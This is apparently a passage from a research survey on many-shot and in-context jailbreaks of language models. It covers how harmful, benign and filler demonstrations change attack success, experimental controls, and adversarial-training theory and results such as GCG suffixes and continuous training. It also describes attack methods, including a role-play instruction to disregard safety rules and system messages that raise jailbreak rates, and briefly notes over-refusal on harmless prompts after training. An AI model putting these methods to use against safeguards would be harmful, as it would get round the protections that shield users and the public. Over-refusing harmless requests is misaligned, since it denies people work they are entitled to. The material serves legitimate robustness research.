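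If context has no other effect, a hundred copies of one demonstration should also carry as much evidence as a hundred different demonstrations of equal strength. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* avoids this implausible result by subtracting a penalty for each pair of similar demonstrations.

The same paper looked for the two modes in one of its test models, Qwen3-VL-8B. It grouped the model's internal states under different prompts and found that two clusters fitted better than one, three or four. That agrees with the theory, but the clusters may simply reflect the kinds of prompt in the experiment. The test also doesn't show whether each mode stays the same as the context grows.

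### Long prompts without harmful demonstrations

Kim and colleagues raised the main objection in 2025. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 and concluded that context length mattered more than the number of demonstrations, and that the demonstrations did not have to be harmful.

The effect of length is clearest in the results for Qwen2.5 7B. With 128 harmful demonstrations, the attack success rate was 92% when each demonstration had about 1,000 tokens, 4% with about 250, and 2% with about 65. But a longer demonstration usually contains a longer harmful answer, which may carry more evidence, meaning a larger Δ in the mixture theory. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the attack succeeded more often because of length itself or because the model learned more from each demonstration.

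Replacing the harmful demonstrations with other text is a better test. Kim and colleagues tried benign question-and-answer pairs, a single benign pair repeated, and essays by the investor Paul Graham. They also used "Lorem ipsum", a scrambled Latin dummy text, both as prose and in question-and-answer form. The table gives the success rates when each kind of text filled the context window.

| Model | No examples | Harmful pairs | Benign pairs | One benign pair repeated | Dummy text as pairs | Dummy text as prose | Essays |
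|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 87% | 71% | 8% | 10% | 18% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36% | 14% | 4% | 0% | 12% | 27% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 85% | 33% | 85% | 76% | 95% | 15% |

For Llama 3.1 70B, dummy prose was more effective than harmful demonstrations, and repeating one benign pair was equally effective. The contrast was greater in some shorter prompts. With eight examples, attacks on this model succeeded 4% of the time when the examples were harmful and 90% when they were benign. Kim and colleagues suggest that models pick up a general tendency to respond rather than a specifically harmful pattern.

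If they are right, a high success rate may show that a model's refusals fail in long or unusual contexts, which is a safety problem, but it would not show that the model had learned from harmful examples.

### How far the objection goes

These results clearly depend on what the prompt contains and not only on its length, although harmful content is not always the most effective. A single benign pair of roughly 250 tokens raised the jailbreak success rate for Llama 3.1 70B from 3% to 83%. At the full 128,000 tokens, the same model's rate was 95% with dummy prose but 15% with essays.

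Another difficulty is that Kim and colleagues put the Secret Role instruction at the top of the prompt in all of these comparisons. It tells the model to play a part and disregard its safety rules, which is itself a jailbreak attempt. The filler may have made the model more likely to obey this instruction, in which case the experiment shows how two attacks combine.

With an ordinary, safe instruction, 512 harmful demonstrations still jailbroke Qwen2.5 7B on 92% of requests and Llama 3.1 70B on 78%. The rate was 22% for Qwen2.5 14B and below 5% for the other three models in the table. The corresponding filler tests all used Secret Role, so it is unclear whether essays or dummy text would have worked under the safe instruction.

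Under the safe instruction, the success rate for Qwen2.5 7B was 2% with 128 demonstrations, 10% with 256 and 92% with 512. Refusals may have broken down near the limit of the context window, but the mixture theory can also explain the late jump. If the harmful component always complies and the safe one never does, the log odds of success rise in a straight line as demonstrations are added. A line through the results for 256 and 512 demonstrations predicts a rate of about 1% with 128, close to the actual 2%. Prompt length and the number of demonstrations rose together in this test, so either explanation fits.

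The judging may also be unreliable. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the model had rejected or accepted each request. With 128,000 tokens of dummy text in the prompt, a model might give an irrelevant reply that does neither, and GPT-4o could count it as harmful. GPT-4o was 96% accurate on 500 question-and-answer pairs, but these came from existing data sets, not from replies to very long prompts.

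Some of the differences between models probably come from training. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful demonstrations than to benign ones, as the learning account predicts. After tuning, it was more vulnerable to benign ones. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 specifically to resist many-shot jailbreaks, so a list of harmful demonstrations may have become a cue to refuse. A model can resist this kind of example and still learn from others.

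Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro showed yet another pattern. With 512 examples, its success rate was 31% for harmful demonstrations, 3% for a repeated benign pair and 1% for a repeated harmful pair. This suggests that the model was learning from varied harmful examples. But the success rate for essays peaked at 49% at a shorter length, slightly above the 46% peak for harmful demonstrations.

Finally, the 512 harmful demonstrations were based on public data. If developers had used some of that data to train models to refuse, these demonstrations would be weaker than newly written ones.

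### Adding benign demonstrations to harmful ones

The strongest reply to the objection comes from Dai and Patel, who varied the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations separately. They tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests, with two random draws of demonstrations for each. They kept the target requests separate from the demonstrations and cut every demonstration to at most 2,000 characters. They measured compliance as the share of responses that a classifier did not label as refusals.

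One experiment held the total number of demonstrations fixed and changed the harmful share. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B. The harmful share should not have changed compliance if the models had learned only that the assistant complies, or had responded only to prompt length. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, resisted nearly all of the prompts, although the harmful share had a small, statistically significant effect on it when there were more demonstrations.

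In another experiment they fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones in front of them. This lengthens the prompt without removing any harmful demonstration or moving it away from the target. They summarised the results with

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ × log(N_h + 1) + β₂ × log(N_b + 1)

N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations, and β₂ measures what the benign ones do. With natural logarithms, adding 31 benign demonstrations multiplies the odds of compliance by 32^β₂:

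| Model | β₂ | Effect of 31 benign demonstrations on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | Down by about 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | Down by about 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 | No significant change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Up by about 12% |

Longer prompts led to less compliance for Gemma and Llama. The Llama 3.1 8B result is especially useful because Kim and colleagues tested the same model and found benign examples more effective than harmful ones. The reason for the conflict is uncertain because the two experiments differ in their instructions, demonstrations, requests and judges. They also cover different prompt lengths. At about four characters per token, 128 demonstrations of 2,000 characters come to 64,000 tokens, half the maximum that Kim and colleagues used. The models may still stop refusing when prompts are longer than that.

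*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* supports the same conclusion for much shorter prompts. Across seven models and three types of attack, adding four benign demonstrations to four harmful ones lowered the success rate in all 21 cases, by 0.6 to 10.9 percentage points, whereas adding four more harmful ones always raised it. The paper treats benign demonstrations as examples of safe behaviour, such as refusals, so they may not be comparable to the ordinary helpful answers that Dai and Patel used.

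The effect of benign examples also depends on the stage of training. Dai and Patel tested OLMo after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Benign examples increased harmful compliance after supervised fine-tuning (β₂ = +0.092) but had no detectable effect after preference optimisation. The general tendency to respond that Kim and colleagues describe may therefore exist in only some models.

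### The disagreement over topic variety

If models learn from demonstrations, the topics of those demonstrations should matter. Anil and colleagues tested this by asking for help with deception while leaving deception out of the demonstrations. Demonstrations about discrimination alone did not work, but demonstrations from all the other categories worked as well as the standard attack. Most of the other target topics they tried showed a similar pattern.

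Length does not easily explain this. It also conflicts with the simplest mixture theory, in which there is only one harmful component, so evidence about discrimination should transfer to deception. A model that learns a separate rule for each topic, and generalises after seeing several topics, would fit better.

Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for variety, but their results did vary by topic. When the context window was full, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 43% with demonstrations about discrimination to 100% with demonstrations about crime, compared with 85% for the varied set. Discrimination was also the topic that failed to transfer in Anil and colleagues' experiment.

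The two studies measured different things. Anil and colleagues kept the target's topic out of the demonstrations, whereas Kim and colleagues tested each single-topic set of demonstrations on the same 50 requests, some of which may have matched its topic. A match could make a single-topic set more effective and hide a benefit of variety.

The sources of the answers may also hide the effect of topic variety. The answers in the varied set all came from public data, but an uncensored model wrote some of those in the single-topic sets. If novelty matters, as Kim and colleagues suggest, the single-topic sets had an advantage unrelated to their topics.

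Later evidence supports Anil and colleagues. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* kept the number of demonstrations at eight and drew them from one, two, four or eight categories. Every increase in variety raised the success rate for every model. In the text-based tests, going from one category to eight raised it from 26% to 42% for GPT-5.4 and from 28% to 44% for Gemini 3.5. More categories also make it more likely that one demonstration matches the target's topic, so part of the gain may come from matching. Variety probably helps in short prompts, but its effect near the limit of a long context window is uncertain.

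### Changing unrelated context

Even a short, unrelated text can change how well an attack works. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful requests and the attack the same and changed only the system message. They used five descriptions of personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness, none of which mentioned safety. They tested seven open models with three attacks on 50 AdvBench requests.

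In the most extreme case, describing Llama 2 7B as conscientious raised an attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, or from 1 request to 29. Describing Llama 3.1 8B as agreeable lowered another attack's rate from 54% to 2%. The descriptions changed how well the models resisted attacks, but they did not make the models comply by themselves, since the success rate without an attack was 0% under every system message.

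Park and colleagues also report that at least one description raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. Chance alone would produce about the same count. If the default message and the five descriptions were equally effective, one of the descriptions would have the highest rate in five cases out of six, or 17.5 of 21, ignoring ties. The large individual shifts are much better evidence, although the largest did not carry over to other requests. On two other data sets, with refusal phrases as the measure, the same attack on Llama 2 7B scored 0% under every system message.

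Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each description for Llama 2 13B to check that the meaning of the descriptions mattered. The trait accounted for about 74% of the variation in success rates between paraphrases. They also tried 15 role descriptions that ordinary users had shared online. One describing a philosophy tutor raised the success rate from 14% to 64%, and one describing a performance engineer lowered it to 4%.

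None of the three attacks used harmful demonstrations, so in-context jailbreak tests may show larger or smaller shifts. But these results show that context can greatly change a success rate even when the model has no harmful examples to learn from.

Chen and colleagues found that harmful demonstrations move a model's internal representation of the target request away from a region associated with refusal, and they interpret this as a process similar to fine-tuning. But Park and colleagues found that system messages also shift representations along a direction related to refusal, and that the size of these shifts closely tracks success rates. Such shifts are therefore not reliable evidence that a model has learned from demonstrations.

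### The controls a valid test needs

A researcher can separate these explanations by giving each target request five kinds of context:

- no added context
- filler of the same length as the harmful demonstrations
- benign demonstrations
- refusal demonstrations
- harmful demonstrations

The system message, target requests, sampling settings and judge should stay the same throughout. The differences between the success rates then have the following meanings:

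| Difference in success rate | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Filler minus no context | The effect of length and of having any unrelated text in the prompt |
| Benign demonstrations minus filler | The effect of the dialogue format and of a helpful assistant |
| Harmful minus benign demonstrations | The effect of harmful requests together with compliant answers |
| Refusal minus benign demonstrations | The effect of harmful requests together with refusals |
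| Harmful minus refusal demonstrations | The effect of compliance instead of refusal, with the requests held fixed |

The last difference tests most directly whether a model learns from the assistant's behaviour, because the requests in the two prompts are identical. But refusals can make this difference large by lowering the success rate, even if harmful demonstrations don't raise it. The researcher should therefore also check that harmful demonstrations produce a higher success rate than filler and benign demonstrations.

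The results of Kim and colleagues show how this works, although they did not test refusals. For Llama 3.1 70B with a full context window, the success rate was 3% with no examples, 15% with essays, 33% with benign pairs and 85% with harmful pairs. With essays as the filler, the 82-point rise consists of 12 points for filler, 18 for helpful dialogue and 52 for harmful content. With dummy prose as the filler, it consists of 92 points for filler, minus 62 for helpful dialogue and 52 for harmful content. Because the first two figures depend so heavily on the filler, testing a single kind is not enough.

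The 52-point difference for harmful content does not depend on the filler and is good evidence that harmful demonstrations had an effect of their own. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same difference is 16 points, which is about the margin of error for two independent samples of 50 requests. With only eight examples, however, the difference for Llama 3.1 70B is minus 86 points. Harmful content can therefore reduce success in a short prompt and increase it in a long one, so the five conditions need testing at several prompt lengths.

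*When Refusals Fail* (2025) is a useful example of how to choose and place filler. Its tests of AI agents with long contexts used random tokens, unrelated fiction, encyclopaedia articles related to the task, and descriptions of other tasks. The filler came either before or after the task, which helps to separate the effect of length from that of position. The results of Park and colleagues are a reason to use several samples of each kind of filler, since one passage may have an unusual effect.

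Benign demonstrations should resemble the harmful ones as closely as possible. Dai and Patel had a model rewrite 1,492 harmful requests as harmless ones with the same general sentence structure. Refusals are harder to match because they are usually much shorter than compliant answers. A researcher can write longer refusals or add neutral text to each one to keep the number of turns and tokens the same.

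If the attack includes an instruction to ignore safety rules, the researcher should run all five conditions both with and without it. Otherwise, if attacks succeed more often with filler, the researcher can't tell whether long prompts weaken refusals in general or make this instruction more effective.

Even with these controls, the success rate can miss learning that does not lead to compliance. Dai and Patel tested for this by starting every demonstrated answer with a fixed phrase. When the phrase was "Answer:", Llama 3.1 8B copied it in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had learned the format from the demonstrations even though it refused the request. Gemma 4 31B, however, copied a friendly opening in 52.1% of its compliant responses but only 0.1% of its refusals. A copied phrase is therefore good evidence of learning from the demonstrations, but its absence from a refusal doesn't show that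 the model learned nothing.

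## Jailbreaks as a test of mathematical theories of in-context learning

Researchers also use jailbreak tests to check whether theorems about in-context learning hold for real language models. They first prove a result about a model small enough to analyse exactly, such as how much its errors can grow when an attacker alters its examples. They then attack real models and see whether the success rates follow the same pattern. The proofs are about fitting straight lines to numbers, so the hard part is showing that they apply to refusals.

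### Learning a straight line from examples

The usual task is linear regression. The prompt contains N pairs of an input x and a label y, followed by a new input x_q. One hidden rule, y = w · x, produces all the labels in a prompt, and w changes from prompt to prompt. The model must predict the label of x_q from the pairs alone. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the task is useful because statisticians know the natural ways to solve it, so researchers can compare a model's answers with the answers those methods give.

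The model is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, reduced to a single layer. It also lacks softmax, a nonlinear step in how a normal transformer weighs the parts of its prompt. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that the best version of this model performs one step of gradient descent. In effect, it starts from the guess w = 0 and adjusts it once, in the direction that reduces the error on the examples fastest. If each input is a single number from a standard normal distribution, this works out as

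prediction = x_q × (x₁y₁ + … + x_N y_N) / (N + 2)

Suppose w is 2 and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (−1, −2) and (0, 0). The products add up to 12, and 12 / 6 = 2, so the model has found the rule. For x_q = 3 it correctly predicts 6. (These numbers were picked to come out exactly. With most prompts the prediction would be slightly off.)

An attacker can make the model predict 100 by changing only one label. Replacing (1, 2) with (1, 190) raises the sum of the products to 200 and the prediction to 3 × 200 / 6 = 100. Replacing (1, 2) with (95, 2) has the same effect.

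### Altering one example without limit

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* that an attacker can force the model to output any target value by replacing any one of the examples in the prompt. The attack works on essentially any prompt and at every stage of the model's training, and the attacker can keep either the example's input or its label looking normal. It works because the model cannot detect and discard an outlier. Hijacking, as Anwar and colleagues call this attack, forces one particular output, whereas a jailbreak succeeds with any unsafe output.

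They also trained larger transformers, built like GPT-2, on the same task, with 40 examples of 20 numbers each. An attacker who searched for the best change could still force roughly the chosen answer by altering one input, but usually had to alter several labels to do the same. Attacks calculated from the theorem's formulas caused large errors in these models, but not the errors the attacker wanted. The theorem's exact prediction therefore failed on a more realistic network, even on the same task.

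Adversarial training against three altered examples made models much more robust to seven, and adding it at the end of training worked about as well as using it from the start. Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately after training on altered labels and very little after training on altered inputs. Extra layers gave no consistent benefit, although *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, 2026) derives a bound in which the tolerable change grows with model capacity.

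### Training on a few altered examples

Someone attacking a language model can't make unlimited changes, because every token has to come from a fixed vocabulary. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) therefore limited the size of each change. Their attacker adds M correctly labelled examples to the end of the prompt and moves each added input by at most ε.

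With a limit of this kind, the number of altered examples matters. Suppose the attacker can move each existing input in the prompt above by at most 0.5. The best single change turns (2, 4) into (2.5, 4) and raises the prediction from 6 to 7. Moving all the inputs raises it to 8.

Fu and colleagues proved that if training uses M_train altered examples and the attack uses M_test, the average squared error under attack is at most

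O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

Here d is the number of coordinates in each input, N is the number of unaltered examples, and O(·) leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the numbers of altered examples. If M_test becomes four times as large, M_test² becomes 16 times as large, and doubling M_train cancels the increase. So the number of altered examples in training needs to grow only as fast as the square root of the number in the attack. This doesn't mean that training on 10 altered examples protects against 100, because the constants are unknown.

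To test the idea, Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, the automated attack that came with AdvBench. GCG searches for a string of tokens, which usually looks like gibberish, and adds it to the end of a harmful request. The training suffixes had 5 to 50 tokens (M_train) and the attack suffixes had 5 to 120 (M_test). For every model, the attack success rate rose with √M_test / M_train (correlation above 0.7).

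The benefit was clear in a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model. Without adversarial training, GCG succeeded on at least 92% of requests at every suffix length. After training with 5-token suffixes, its success rate was 11% for 5-token attacks but 68% for 120-token attacks. After training with 20-token suffixes, the rate stayed between 6% and 12% at every length.

Short training suffixes can clearly protect against longer ones, but the evidence for a square root is weaker. Any rule in which longer training suffixes help and longer attack suffixes hurt would produce a positive correlation, including M_test / M_train without the root. In some results, longer attacks were less successful. For example, when Llama 3 8B had trained with 30-token suffixes, GCG's success rate fell from 11% for 5-token attacks to 1% for 120-token attacks. Perhaps the model had learned to recognise long strings of gibberish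 better than short ones.

The correlation was also weak or absent in many tests with four other suffix attacks. For Llama 3 8B, the coefficients ranged from −0.12 to 0.26. Fu and colleagues explain that for two of these attacks, adversarial training had usually cut the success rate to nearly zero, which left little variation to measure.

They also tried an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix. Training with 5-token suffixes reduced the attack's success rate against Vicuna 7B from 84% to 53%, and training with 50-token suffixes reduced it to 55%, so the length of the suffixes made no clear difference.

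### Training on altered embeddings

Searching for suffixes is slow, and each of these training runs took roughly 9 to 20 hours. Continuous adversarial training avoids the search. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, by looking it up in an embedding matrix. The developer alters these numbers directly to make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. The altered embeddings don't have to match any real text, so it is not obvious why this training protects against attacks made of real text.

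Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, looked for an explanation by adding an embedding matrix to the regression model. They proved that the error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The attacker moves M of the N inputs by at most ρ each. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change that training makes to any embedding. The σ values are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller, which improves the bound. But training also changes the embedding matrix, so this conclusion assumes that a larger radius does not make the singular values much worse.

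The bound is also smaller when the singular values are close together. With ε = 1, the fraction is (1 + 81) / (1 + 1) = 41 for singular values of 1 and 3, but (16 + 16) / (16 + 1), or about 1.9, when both are 2. Fu and Wang therefore added to the training objective a penalty equal to a constant times the sum of the squared differences between the singular values and their mean.

They tested continuous training with and without the penalty on six language models. Four of the six attacks add a suffix, one uses a fixed role-play prompt, and one uses a second model to rewrite the request. The success rates below are averages of the published figures for the six attacks. The win rate, a measure of usefulness, is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, after an adjustment for length.

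| Model | Attack success: original | Continuous training | With penalty | Win rate: original | Continuous training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 77% | 37% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86% | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91% | 77% | 74% |
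| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64% | 42% | 40% |

Continuous training made every model harder to jailbreak but less useful. Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. This is fair for Vicuna, which became much more useful and slightly less robust, and for Llama 2, which became much more robust and slightly less useful. But the penalty didn't improve both measures for any model, and it made both worse for Llama 3.1 and Gemma, in some cases only slightly.

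Besides adding the penalty, Fu and Wang also changed the weight on the loss for attacked prompts, from 0.5 in ordinary continuous training to 0.1 in the version with the penalty. The lower weight could by itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful. Testing this would require training with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty.

If the penalty were responsible, its strength should matter. Fu and Wang varied it from 0.2 to 1.0 and found no clear trend. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate was 13.8% at 0.2, 30.0% at 0.6 and 16.2% at 1.0. They suspect that their optimiser, which rescales each update, cancels much of the effect of changing the strength.

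### Where the step to language models is weak

The two bounds don't guarantee that the trained model does better than one that has learned nothing from its examples. A model that ignores its prompt and always predicts zero can't be attacked, and in the setting of Fu and colleagues its average error is half the sum of the input variances. Their full bound is at least four times that error, and the explicit bound in Fu and Wang's proof is at least twice it.

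The formula for the trained model suggests this is a real concern. With 40 clean examples of 20 numbers each, all drawn from a standard normal distribution, the model's predictions on clean prompts average 66% of the correct value without adversarial training. If training adds ten altered examples with ε = √20, which fits the assumption Fu and colleagues make about ε, the average falls to about 6%. The model gains robustness mostly by responding less to its examples. The lower win rates in the table might reflect something similar in language models, but they could equally come from too much training on refusals.

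It is also doubtful that language models learn from examples by gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the supporting experiments mostly use models trained specifically for in-context learning, while language models acquire the ability from ordinary text. In tests on LLaMA 7B, they found that in-context learning and gradient descent responded differently to the order of the examples. Order makes no difference in the formula for the small model, because the products are added up, but Dai and Patel found that the order of harmful and benign demonstrations strongly affected compliance.

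Altered examples also correspond only loosely to attack text. Fu and colleagues treat each token in a prompt as one example and the next token as its label. They represent a token as a vector of zeros with a single one, so swapping one token for another always changes the vector by a distance of √2. But their bound assumes that ε grows in proportion to √d, and in this representation d is the vocabulary size, so √d is about 316 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The tokens of a harmful request also don't come from a hidden linear rule that the model has to recover.

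Harmful demonstrations fit the theory even less well. The theorems concern robustness to corrupted demonstrations, whereas harmful demonstrations are consistent with one another. If all 40 examples in a regression prompt follow the same rule, the correct prediction follows it too, and the set-up forbids no value of w. A theorem about this set-up can't explain why a language model should refuse to learn from consistent examples.

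A newer theorem avoids some of these problems. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) leaves the examples clean and lets the attacker alter only the query, which is closer to an attack on a single request. The task is to sort points into two groups. Kumano proved that after adversarial training on enough such tasks, a linear transformer with enough layers and enough examples in the prompt can come as close as desired to the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack. Ordinary training can't achieve this even with unlimited data. A model that ignores its examples would not satisfy the theorem, because the comparison is with the best possible classifier. But the robust model may be less accurate on clean queries, and the task still has nothing that corresponds to a refusal.

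### Other explanations for a low success rate

When adversarial training lowers a jailbreak's success rate, the result confirms that the training works against that attack, but it supports the theory only to the extent that other explanations predict a different result. Most people would expect a model to resist attacks similar to those in its training, even without a theorem about regression.

A rival explanation is that the outcome depends mainly on which prompts the training covers. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) applied continuous training to Llama 3 8B, limiting the number of steps in the search for a perturbation but not the perturbation's radius. The success rate of GCG fell from 39% to 4%, and that of random changes to a request's letters from 99% to 0%. But when another language model wrote natural-sounding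 prompts likely to lead to a harmful answer, the rate fell only from 98% to 88%. If training on changes to embeddings protected against real text in general, these prompts should have failed too.

Hu and colleagues then added natural-sounding prompts like these to the training data, and the rate fell to 32%. Training on them without altering any embeddings lowered the rate to 23%, but left the model vulnerable to random letter changes, which succeeded on 88% of requests. Each part of the training mainly protected against the attacks it resembled.

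Over-refusal is another possible explanation, because a model that refuses more of everything will score better on any jailbreak test. In the same experiment, continuous training lowered Llama 3 8B's answer rate on harmless but suspicious-looking XSTest prompts from 66% to 46%.

Robustness can also improve for reasons that have nothing to do with in-context learning. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) gave more weight in training to the attacked prompts that a model handled worst. This cut the average attack success rate against one adversarially trained version of Mistral 7B from 44% to 21%. The theory behind the method concerns how to weight training examples and would apply even to a model that could not learn from its prompt. A gain of that size therefore can't show that Fu and Wang's account is right.

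### A closer test

A better test would attack models with harmful demonstrations, since these are at least examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues do this for a different theory. They argue that reading harmful demonstrations has the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them one at a time, and that a safe demonstration should partly undo that effect. The theory may explain why their refusal demonstration works best at the end of the prompt, since later updates can override earlier ones. But a model that copied the most recent answer would behave much the same way.

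Researchers could test a more specific prediction of the square-root rule by training copies of one model on attack prompts with 8, 16 and 32 harmful demonstrations, then attacking each copy with longer and longer prompts. If the first copy resists prompts with up to 64 demonstrations, the rule predicts that the second should resist up to about 256 and the third up to about 1,024. If protection grows only in proportion to the number of demonstrations in training, the figures should be 128 and 256. The copies would need the same amount of training and the same weight on refusals, because a difference in either could produce the same pattern.

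Existing results can't settle this. The training that Anil and colleagues tried did not stop harmful answers from becoming more likely in longer attacks, but that is compatible with the bound, which also rises with attack length if the training stays the same. The flat curves in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* cover only attacks as long as its training prompts. The paper argues that the curves are unlikely to start falling in longer attacks, because Anil and colleagues saw no such change in slope on larger models, even with hundreds of demonstrations.

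The test should also include a harmless task the model can learn only from its prompt, such as sorting sentences into "foo" and "bar". In the regression theory, adversarial training makes a model less responsive to all examples, so its score on this task should fall as its resistance to harmful demonstrations rises. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, the fine-tuned model resisted harmful demonstrations and still matched the original model on a task of this kind. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned which demonstrations not to follow, an ability the linear transformer doesn't have.

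## Comparison with accuracy when examples are wrong

Researchers measured how well in-context learning handles bad examples before anyone used harmful demonstrations as an attack. They take an ordinary task with known answers, corrupt the demonstrations, and count how often the model still answers the query correctly. This measures robustness to corrupted demonstrations rather than the resistance to harmful ones that jailbreak tests measure. Model size seems to have opposite effects in the two kinds of test. In a 2026 experiment, larger models mostly tolerated more wrong labels, but in 2024 Anil and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer harmful demonstrations before they complied.

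### Wrong and noisy labels

The simplest way to make a demonstration wrong is to flip its label, for instance by calling a positive review negative. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped labels on six two-label tasks, using 16 demonstrations per label. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered 90.3% of queries correctly when the demonstrations had correct labels, but only 22.5% when every label was flipped, so it usually gave the flipped label. A model that ignored the demonstrations would have stayed near 90%. The accuracy of small models changed little.

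Whether 22.5% is a bad score depends on what the user wants. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training models on arbitrary labels and treats following flipped labels as the goal. By that standard, a perfect model would reverse every answer, so text-davinci-002 did rather well.

Random labels are a milder test. On a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are wrong, so they carry no information about the rule. Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered one model's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and another's by 5.0. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports a far larger effect on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Accuracy was 90.3% with correct labels, 53.6% with random ones and 49.4% when all were wrong. It was 75.5% with no demonstrations, so the model did better without demonstrations than with randomly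 labelled ones.

Newer models also respond to flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on SST-2 with eight demonstrations. Accuracy was 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so the model gave the flipped answer slightly more than half the time. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't learn a reversed rule, partly because the "semantic override rate" was zero for all eight models tested. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model.

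Accuracy also can't distinguish a model that follows the wrong labels from one that makes other mistakes. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted answers into four groups: those that fit the new meaning of the labels, those that fit the old meaning, other valid labels, and invalid output. They first swapped the written definitions of the categories and gave no demonstrations. On news reports about protests, Mistral 7B followed the new definitions 11% of the time and the old meanings 56%. But relabelling the demonstrations did redirect the predictions of the models they tested, so demonstrations can change how a model uses a label even where a written definition often fails to.

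When labels are numbers, researchers add random noise instead of flipping them. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to fit linear functions from examples, as in the regression theories. The models did about as well as with clean labels until the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise reached 0.45, roughly 10% of the clean labels' standard deviation of about 4.5. Training on noisy labels made the models more robust to heavy noise, but the smallest model then did noticeably worse on clean prompts.

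Small transformers can tolerate more wrong examples when the labels are yes-or-no. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), a model memorised a prompt with 20% of its labels flipped and still labelled every clean query correctly.

### Tampered text and changed order

An attacker can also alter the text of the demonstrations without changing their labels, as Wang and colleagues did in 2023. On DBpedia, a topic classification task, their changes to characters and words cut LLaMA 7B's accuracy with eight demonstrations from 77.8% to 1.8%.

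Wang and colleagues report accuracy before and after the attack as well as the attack success rate, and their results show why all three are needed. On a task that sorts questions into six types, with one demonstration, the attack succeeded on 25% of the questions that GPT2-XL had answered correctly and on 42% of those that LLaMA 7B had. GPT2-XL is more robust by attack success rate alone, but its accuracy was only 20.0% before the attack, little better than guessing, and 14.8% afterwards. LLaMA's accuracy fell further, from 53.4% to 31.0%, but was still about twice GPT2-XL's.

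Changing the order of demonstrations can cause errors even when the demonstrations are correct. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested the same four film-review examples in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy was above 85% for some orders and about 50%, which is chance, for others. A good order for one model was not reliably good for another. *OptiSeq* (2025) found that reordering just three examples moved accuracy by about 17 percentage points on text classification.

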